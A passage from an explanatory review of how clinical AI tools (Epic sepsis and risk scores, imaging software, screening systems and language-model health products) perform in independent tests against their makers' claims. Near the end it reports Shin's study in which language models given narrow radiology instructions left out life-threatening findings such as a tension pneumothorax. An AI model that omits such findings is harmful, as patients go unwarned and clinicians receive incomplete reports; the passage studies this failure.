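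Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first suspicious order, and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out anything clinicians had ordered. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the thinner record may account for more than half of that drop. Whatever the cause, the warning comes too late for a nurse on the ward.

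The alerts performed similarly at two public emergency departments in Houston where they were switched on. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, analysed 145,885 visits from 2023. When only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert was counted, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had started, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

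PPV in the Houston data rises to 31.4% if the whole hospital stay counts, but that figure includes the late alerts as correct. Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random, which caught only 1.27% of cases in the six-hour window, so version 1 was clearly better than guessing at that task. The random alert had about the same specificity and negative predictive value as the real one, which is normal when a condition is rare and an alert seldom fires.

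Version 1's performance also varied between hospitals. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Patel and colleagues list results for the study's nine hospitals. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. Very ill patients without sepsis look a lot like patients with it, so the model was least able to tell them apart at the hospitals with the most sepsis.

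### Epic's other risk scores

Epic sells several other risk scores. A March 2026 meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues compared the scores' accuracy in 22 outside studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, with Epic's own figures.

| Tool | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Intensive care transfer or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
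| Sepsis model, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| ICU mortality model | Death of a patient in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

The claims for the Deterioration Index and the intensive care model held up, although only one study had tested the intensive care model. Patel and colleagues conclude that no tool exceeded 0.79, but this conclusion covers only the five tools with enough studies to pool.

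They also count the readmission model among the tools that fell short, but the difference is small. Epic's interval is 0.73 to 0.74 and the pooled interval is 0.68 to 0.73, so they meet at 0.73 after rounding. Duke Raleigh Hospital measured 0.76, better than Epic's figure. The lowest result, 0.51, came from 467 patients having intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, a group very different from general inpatients.

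The difference for the End-of-Life Care Index is much larger, partly because of case mix. Two of the three studies tested the index only on people with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third followed 215,731 adults aged 65 or over and found 0.82. A random-effects average gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones when results vary this much, so the two cancer studies, with about 2,150 patients between them, pulled the average well below 0.82. Even the largest study's result is below 0.89, though. Case mix does not explain the no-show model's shortfall, because its larger study, with 92,457 outpatients, found an AUROC of only 0.58.

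A tool whose AUROC matches its developer's claim can still produce many false alerts. In the largest study of the Deterioration Index, alerts at a threshold of 41 identified half the patients who deteriorated, with a PPV of 6%, or about sixteen false alerts for each true one. Raising the threshold to 54 increased PPV to 14% but reduced sensitivity to 24%.

Nor does a threshold keep its meaning from one group of patients to another. Two of the End-of-Life studies used a threshold of 45:

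| | Patients with metastatic cancer | Adults aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Died within the study period | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 23% |
| Specificity | 70% | 98% |
| PPV | 38% | 22% |

Among 1,000 cancer patients, the index would flag about 146 of the 232 who died and about 230 who did not. Among 1,000 older adults, it would flag about six of the 27 who died and about 20 others. A cancer clinic might find the first result good enough to prompt conversations about care, but a general practice using the same threshold would miss three-quarters of the patients who died. Patel and colleagues advise each hospital to set its own threshold by net benefit rather than rely on Epic's general guidelines.

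Epic did not dispute the numbers. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. The spokesperson added that the meta-analysis's main advice, to validate and customise locally, matches Epic's guidance.

The first point is fair, but in August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of the sepsis model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2. The meta-analysis may even overstate how well the older tools perform, because Patel and colleagues excluded conference abstracts and papers that gave no AUROC, where poor results may be more common.

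### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. Epic also trained it on a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure.

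Several of the researchers who had criticised version 1 took part in the first large test of its successor. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) checked the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic staff had claimed in an online meeting with them. They analysed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

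| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, over four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median length of stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Epic's claim held, with AUROCs above its range at two sites, inside it at one and just below it at one. But at a threshold where the model misses four in ten sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged stays did not involve sepsis. In 1,000 stays at Michigan, the model would flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and about 163 without it. The AUROC was also a poor guide to how reliable a site's alerts were. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more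 than three times as common.

The thresholds also varied, from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

Epic recommends ignoring the model's first-hour scores for patients who do not yet have a blood count, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a count. If these patients are counted as misses, the model's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth. Alerts may not have helped these patients much, because under Sepsis-3 a patient has sepsis only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics. But a hospital that expects the software to monitor every arriving patient should know about the gap.

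Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, though by less than a comparison with the 2021 Michigan test suggests. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.63 in that test, but when Wong and colleagues ran it in the background on the same patients as version 2, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The newer study included emergency visits, and half of all patients at Emory and MetroHealth left within about five hours. Many of them were probably easy to rule out, which would raise any model's AUROC. Comparing the two versions on the same patients is fairer, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

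It also did better on the test that version 1 had failed. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores that came after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The median warning time before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

One weakness of the study is that version 2's alerts were live. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert could help create the case it was counted as predicting. The sepsis rate at each site stayed about the same after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

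### Scoring each stay or each prediction

The PPV of 2% to 4% in the table and the PPV of 13% to 26% come from the same model, patients and thresholds. They differ because Wong and colleagues counted a different unit for each.

To evaluate a model per stay, a researcher checks whether a patient's score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. To evaluate it per prediction, the researcher checks whether sepsis followed each score within a set time. Suppose a patient scores above the threshold for ten hours on the first day and develops sepsis on the third. This counts as one correct alert per stay, but as 40 false alerts per prediction with a four-hour limit, because the model makes a prediction every 15 minutes and sepsis followed none of them within four hours.

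The better method depends on what staff do with an alert. Scoring per stay suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watchlist. Scoring per prediction is more accurate for a nurse who has to decide whether to act now, although it overstates interruptions if the software silences repeat alerts.

To see how far apart the two methods can be, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied both to 31,951 stays in a three-hospital network near Boston. The network ran version 2 silently and had not retrained it. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, they got these results:

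| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-stay AUROC is biased upwards as well as different in meaning. They had used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. False alerts earlier in a sepsis patient's stay were therefore not counted. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

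Tuttle and colleagues' per-prediction AUROC of 0.62 is far below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found over four hours. Retraining may explain some of the difference, but the method probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and averaged the results, while Wong and colleagues appear to have pooled all the hours. Both sepsis and high scores are most common soon after arrival, so pooling raises the AUROC of a model that scores new arrivals higher than patients who have been on the ward for a week. Neither study shows how much retraining helps, because neither tested the original and retrained models on the same patients.

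Silencing repeat alerts, a common remedy for alert fatigue, may also suppress useful ones. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. A false alert soon after arrival can silence the alert that would have come just before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour silence, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but left PPV low.

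### The same model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, before deciding whether to use it. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters and ran it silently on 198,494 later ones. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis, each in official or scientific use.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
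|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's measure of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |

The software, patients and scores were the same in every row, so the 0.09 difference in AUROC comes from the definition alone. The PPV for Sepsis-3 uses a threshold of 9, which best balanced missed cases against false alarms under that definition. The other two PPVs may use different thresholds. But at every threshold, alerts were correct more often under Sepsis-3 than under the other definitions, partly because Sepsis-3 counts the most patients as ill.

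The choice of patients mattered even more. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters and 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore comes from separating people who will soon go home from people who will stay, which emergency doctors do anyway. For the admitted group, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms flagged 36% of patients, caught 69% of the sepsis cases and had a PPV of 19.5%.

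Dutta and colleagues report that the model lost little accuracy when they counted only the scores before treatment. That is true for cultures and antibiotics, but under Sepsis-3, counting only the scores before the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. That analysis may have covered a sicker group, since precision also rose, but the result leaves some doubt about how early the warnings come.

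Epic's document for version 2 gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 and a PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20%. The range differs a little from the one Epic staff gave Wong and colleagues, but the description was accurate either way, including about false alerts. A hospital that read only the AUROC might be surprised that four in five alerts were wrong. No threshold in the Mass General Brigham test gave a PPV above 50%.

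### Whether alerts change care

None of these accuracy studies measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues found only one study, by Cull and colleagues, suggesting that Epic's model might improve outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44% lower after the hospital introduced an alert based on version 1 of the model. But this was a before-and-after comparison that used billing codes, so extra diagnoses of milder cases may explain some of the fall.

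The evidence for sepsis alerts in general is more encouraging. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients, in which alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death and faster treatment. Those systems include many designs besides Epic's, so the association cannot establish that any one product saves lives. Kshatri argues that emergency departments should judge an alert more by how it changes care, including time to antibiotics and overtreatment, than by its AUROC.

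*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* studied two emergency departments in a children's hospital system before and after staff began using a vendor's sepsis alert, which prompted nurses to call a short team meeting about the child. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the alert threshold in use and the timing of the alerts.

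Some care nevertheless became faster. Children with sepsis received their first dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. They received their first antibiotics after 102 minutes instead of 112, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% of children with sepsis (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could easily be chance. Staff also diagnosed sepsis in a larger share of visits once the alert was in use (0.34% against 0.28%), so the second group may have included milder cases. The team meetings may have sped up treatment as much as the model did, and the study design cannot separate their effects.

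### A model that transferred well

Sepsis Watch's first results outside its home hospital were better than those of version 1 of Epic's model. Duke University built it from records of its own patients in 2014 and 2015 and has used it since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's results in sequence and so can account for how they change. In Duke's own tests, its AUROC was 0.882 on patients from the same period as the training data and 0.943 on later patients.

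In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The visits took place in a different state from the training data and more than four years later, and two of the departments had no hospital attached.

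Some features of the test favoured the model. The study used stored records of visits from 2020 and 2021 and covered everyone who came to the emergency department, including the many patients who are easy to rule out. It left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival. Several of the researchers work at Duke, so the test was not fully independent.

SepsisWatch's alerts were about as reliable as those from version 2 of Epic's model. In the preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and PPV ranged from 16.3% to 23.9%. They counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, and they silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one. This count is stricter than Epic's per-stay count, but the two models were tested on different patients with different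 definitions of sepsis, so the results can't be used to rank them.

The department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, had the lowest PPV. At a threshold that made one alert in five correct, the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the main hospital's emergency department but 27% at this department. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent run before switching the alerts on, and this department's manager would have had good reason to ask for one.

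## Software that reads medical images

Image-reading software works mainly from the scan itself, whereas sepsis scores depend heavily on what clinicians order and record. A tumour shows up on a scan whether or not a doctor suspected it, which removes one source of inflated accuracy. However, the accuracy figures in developers' descriptions often come from a few hundred past scans that the developer selected, and hospitals scan a much wider range of people.

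### Test sets and installed tools

To support clearance, a developer typically gathers a fixed set of past scans, has radiologists read each one and compares the software's output with their answers. The set is often enriched, meaning that a far larger share of its scans show disease than a hospital would see. This avoids collecting thousands of unselected scans but makes the results look better than they would in practice. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which tested chest X-ray software on consecutive patients, attributes many of the very high accuracy figures in earlier papers to curated sets like these.

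Buyers may have little evidence beyond the developers' descriptions. Hall (2026), in *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening*, describes a review of the published studies behind 16 CE-marked products. Only four studies (6.7%) were prospective, and none measured patient outcomes. Over half lacked data from more than one centre, and only a quarter used scans from more than one CT machine.

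After installation, the software reads different kinds of scans than it did before, as *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* describes for chest CT. Screening scans usually have thin slices and a standard low dose. Routine scans often have thicker slices and varying doses, and they may show pneumonia-like shadowing or fluid around the lungs as well as nodules.

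How patients are referred also affects how well the software performs. *Performance of lung cancer prediction models* (2025) compared eight models on lung nodules found by screening, found by chance or selected by doctors for biopsy. Software that read a single CT scan did well on the screening nodules but not on the others, and every model did poorly on the biopsy group, probably because doctors had already ruled out the easy cases.

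Even a very large stored set may not settle where the alert threshold should be. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored British mammograms. The software found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2%. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and found a shift in the data that required them to recalibrate the threshold. (Both sensitivities look low partly because the follow-up lasted 39 months, so cancers that surfaced long after the mammogram counted as missed.)

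### A lung-nodule tool in routine use

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) examined the routine output of one installed, FDA-cleared tool that detects lung nodules, names the lobe each one is in and measures it. The study compared the tool's output on 650 consecutive CT scans of adults at Mass General Brigham, all without contrast dye, with the report a specialist chest radiologist had written for each scan. Where the two differed, a senior radiologist decided which was right.

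The tool and the report agreed fully on 104 scans (16.0%). On 340 scans (52.3%), the tool's output was completely discordant, meaning it contained an error that could change the patient's follow-up. On the other 206 (31.7%), it was partially discordant, differing only on minor nodules or details. Of the complete discordances, 180 concerned whether a nodule was present, 70 its size, 50 its lobe and 40 whether it was solid. The senior radiologist agreed with the original report on all but two of the discrepant scans.

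These numbers are alarming, but they can't be compared with the clearance figures because Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity or specificity. They also scored whole scans, so a single mismatch among several nodules was enough to make a scan discordant. They may also have applied the label "complete" too loosely. The paper defines actionable nodules as generally 6 mm or larger, yet two of its published examples of complete discordance are missed nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm. If the team applied the label that way throughout, the 52.3% includes misses that would not have changed anyone's care.

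The design could have distorted the result in either direction. The radiologists could see the tool's output while writing their reports, which may have raised agreement. The senior radiologist saw both the report and the tool's output, and may have been inclined to trust a colleague. The study covered only one vendor, which it does not name, so its result is weak evidence about rival products. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues also did no power analysis, the calculation of how many scans a study needs. This matters little for the main figure, whose 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 56.1%. But they also found no significant difference between men and women or between younger and older patients, and 650 scans could easily be too few to detect a modest one.

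Even with generous allowances, the study is a good reason not to copy the tool's measurements into a report unchecked.

### Plaque measurements from competing products

Running two products on the same scans can show whether they are interchangeable, without settling whether a radiologist's report is a fair standard. Coronary plaque software is easy to compare this way because its output is a number, the volume of fatty and calcified deposits in the heart's arteries on a CT scan. Patients with more plaque have more heart attacks.

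Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, found only a few small studies that tested plaque-measuring products against each other on the same patients. In the largest, with 170 patients, one tool's median plaque volume was 67.0 mm³, about a third higher than the other's 50.8 mm³. One of the two was a prototype that is not on sale. In an older study of 47 patients, measurements of non-calcified plaque from three commercial products correlated only moderately (0.55 to 0.68).

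The scanner also affects the measurement. In the 170-patient study, the average gap between the two tools was 45.3 mm³ on conventional scanners and 15.0 mm³ on photon-counting scanners, a newer type with sharper images. In another study, measured plaque was nearly a third lower on the newer scanners. With a reduction of that size, a patient whose plaque measures 600 mm³ on a conventional scanner, above the 564 mm³ that some research uses to mark high risk, might measure a little over 400 mm³ on a newer one and fall below that threshold without any change in the arteries.

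A developer's validation claim can be true without showing that a tool's measurements are accurate. In a study with seven of the manufacturer's employees among its authors, plaque volumes from HeartFlow's software had a correlation of 0.91 with those from ultrasound taken inside the artery. Correlation measures whether two sets of results rise and fall together, so it would be just as high if the software always gave double the ultrasound volume. A doctor applying a fixed cutoff needs the volumes themselves to match.

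Qin and colleagues say their search was not exhaustive, and AI agents did much of the screening, so they may have missed a larger comparison. The small studies show that a cutoff from one product may not suit another, but they are too small to show how far the leading products differ.

### Chest X-rays and bone age

Project AIR, a Dutch programme, tested nine products from eight vendors on X-rays from Dutch hospitals. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection*, by van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, reports the results. Two of the products estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and according to MedImaging their correlations with the reference standard were 0.987 and 0.989. The two are hard to tell apart on this evidence, but a correlation would not show whether either product's estimates were consistently a few months too high or too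 low.

The seven lung-nodule products varied much more. Diagnostic Imaging's *Four Out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection* covers this part of the study, which used X-rays of 386 patients. Of these, 144 (37%) had nodules, a much larger share than in routine practice. Human readers had an average AUROC of 0.81. Four products scored higher, from 0.86 to 0.93, and the other three did not.

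Ahmed Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield tested seven products in conditions closer to ordinary practice, using X-rays taken for any reason from 5,235 patients at one British centre. Results differed greatly between products, according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*.

| Measure | Lowest product | Highest product |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% |
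| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| PPV | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| False positives beyond those in radiologists' reports | 10 | 2,039 |

Only 72 patients had a visible, confirmed cancer. The least sensitive product found 15 of them and the most sensitive found 56, a gap too large to be due to chance. Three products found more of the tumours than the radiologists had reported, and four found fewer. Agreement between the products was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

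All seven chest X-ray tools had a CE mark (Hall, 2026, *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*). Some of the spread in their sensitivities comes from where each vendor set the threshold, since their AUROCs differ much less. Researchers quoted by Diagnostic Imaging in an earlier comparison suggested that hospitals may need to adjust the threshold after installation. But changing the threshold will not remove the difference between an AUROC of 0.80 and one of 0.94.

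Maiter and colleagues tested the software alone, on images from one X-ray system, so the products could rank differently elsewhere or with a radiologist in charge. They suggest choosing a product based on how the hospital will use it. A hospital that sends flagged patients straight to CT needs few false alarms, while one that uses flags to order the reading queue can accept more false alarms to catch more cancers. HealthManagement's *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* concludes that a product's intended use is not enough for buyers to go on.

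### Diabetic eye screening in England

The largest of these comparisons concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. England's screening programme photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, and up to three trained people grade the images. Software could clear the low-risk patients and leave the rest to human graders.

In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 vendors to take part in a test, and eight agreed. They ran the eight systems on 1.2 million images from north-east London that no vendor had used for training, and compared the results with the final human grades for 201,438 screening visits.

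| System | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | Patients with no visible retinopathy flagged | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
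| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

The eight systems differed least on the most serious disease. All of them flagged at least 95.8% of proliferative cases, and Rudnicka and colleagues judged that they matched or outperformed the first human grader on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. A claim of high sensitivity for sight-threatening disease would have been accurate for all eight.

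The claim would still have left out most of what a screening programme needs to know. In 100,000 visits, MONA would leave about 23,000 for human graders and miss about 1,900 referable cases, nearly all of them mild retinopathy with signs of damage in the central retina. NEC would miss about 160 but leave more than 73,000 visits to grade, which saves little labour. These two products may differ only in how they trade missed cases against grading work. That trade-off doesn't explain the difference between EyeArt and DRISTi, which leave about the same share of visits for human graders, although EyeArt catches 98.2% of referable cases and DRISTi 87.2%.

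Seventeen vendors did not take part, and the results might have been worse if they had, since a company that doubts its product has little reason to enter. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* says such comparisons of named products are still uncommon and reports a similar test of four systems in Tanzania.

### The Swedish mammography trial

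These tests all measure what software outputs, while a Swedish trial called MASAI also looked at what happens to patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the Transpara software first scored each exam. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read the low- and medium-risk exams and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's output to help them.

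| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the AI group required 44% less reading work. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. With AI, sensitivity was 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%.

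A test on stored scans could not have supported this result. Women whose mammograms are cleared by radiologists don't have biopsies, so if software later flags one of those mammograms, researchers can't tell whether it found a tiny cancer or raised a false alarm unless a cancer is diagnosed later. In the Swedish trial, a flag could lead to a recall and a biopsy, so correct extra detections counted. Tests on stored scans also can't measure how radiologists behave when they use the software. They might defer to a wrong score or read less carefully, and the trial's figures include any effects of either. The women in the trial were ordinary participants in a screening programme, not a group selected to include more cancers than usual.

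Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial mainly aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher with AI. It did so narrowly, since the 95% confidence interval allows for a rate up to 18% higher. Finding cancers that would never have caused harm also raises sensitivity. The cancer prevention organisation's panel thinks the extra cancers are unlikely to be of this kind, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but some small invasive cancers grow very slowly, and later screening rounds would give better evidence.

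The trial tested one product, Transpara 1.7, in place of a second radiologist for most women. The result does not establish what it would add in a clinic where a single radiologist reads every mammogram. Larsen and colleagues have since tested a newer version of the software.

Software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reporting queue may not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial of 93,326 X-rays requested by primary care, in which the software reordered the queue on randomly chosen days. Radiologists could see the software's findings on all days, so the trial tested only the reordering. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that chance could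 explain. Prioritisation probably can't do much when most of the delay comes after the X-ray is reported.

### Findings outside the task

A nodule detector that finds every nodule does what its description claims, even if the scan also shows a collapsed lung that the software cannot report. Products that seem to do the same job can differ in which findings they report. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two chest X-ray products, only one of which had separate outputs for fluid in the lungs and for partial lung collapse. In *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*, Morton reports that three fracture tools did well on simple fractures but had limited accuracy with multiple fractures and dislocations.

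How a study defines a finding can also narrow a claim about accuracy. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues checked each X-ray against a CT scan and counted only abnormalities that a radiologist could also see on the X-ray. This is a fair way to test X-ray software, but it excluded 588 of the 783 nodules found on CT, mostly because they were too small. Software with 100% sensitivity on this measure would still have found only a quarter of the nodules.

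General-purpose AI models can describe almost anything in a scan, but they may leave out a dangerous finding when the request is narrow. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and something life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked four models for all significant findings, they reported the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the four, in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the dangerous finding in any case.

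The models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well on a test of nodule assessment alone. A vendor could truthfully publish that figure without telling buyers how often the same output left out an emergency.

Shin's cases were written text, not scans, and other language models judged the answers. None of the models tested was a cleared medical device. A fair objection is that a model told to report only the nodule was just following instructions. Shin replies that people miss things in the same way when a task narrows their attention, and cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan. The size of the effect varied between models. In a smaller test of three stronger models, GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding every time under both narrow instructions, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported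 it in 83% to 96% of cases.

In Shin's test, a second model, used as a check and asked an open question about the same case, caught every omission in 24 cases. It also raised three false alerts in 24 cases with no hidden danger.

An omission matters less when a person also examines the image. At Mass General Brigham, a radiologist reported on every scan and so still looked at the rest of the chest. In English eye screening, if software cleared low-risk patients, no human grader would see their photographs and have the chance to notice anything else in the eye.

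## Chatbots, note-writing tools and other language-model products

A chest X-ray tool can't recommend a drug, but a product built on a language model might, because the underlying model can write about almost anything. The developer limits the model with written instructions and filters, then describes the limited version. A buyer therefore has to check whether the product keeps to its description as well as how accurate it is.

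### Intended purpose and output

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), uses its AI Airlock programme to work through regulatory problems with real products. In February 2026 it held a workshop on intended purpose for regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the discussion and is not a policy. One risk it lists is that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine a language model's output, especially without guardrails.

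The workshop considered two products close to the boundary of medical device law. TORTUS listens to consultations and drafts notes and letters, and its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest-risk class. Nu, a health coach from the digital healthcare company Numan, is offered as a wellness tool outside device law, but Numan plans to have it explain customers' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it started interpreting an individual's data.

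They also thought the wording of the output mattered, and that "You have this disease" probably makes a product a medical device, while "You may have this disease" does not. That distinction is hard to apply to software that can word its answer differently each time. Under a single statement of intended purpose, the same product could give one customer the first sentence and the next customer the second.

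Delegates thought simple disclaimers, such as a reminder that the product can't replace a doctor, were not enough to settle a product's legal status or protect patients. A disclaimer does not stop the model from answering. The delegates preferred technical limits, such as restricting responses to a fixed list of uses. But people who are refused an answer may turn to a general-purpose chatbot without such limits. 24x7 reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranks misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. Narrow instructions can also do harm, as they did in Shin's test of lung-nodule cases.

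These are the delegates' opinions, and the workshop did not measure how often products go beyond their stated purpose. A hospital could estimate this by sending a product a few hundred questions outside that purpose, worded in different ways, and counting the answers that contain a diagnosis. If none of 300 answers contained one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 diagnoses a day for a chatbot that receives 10,000 such questions daily.

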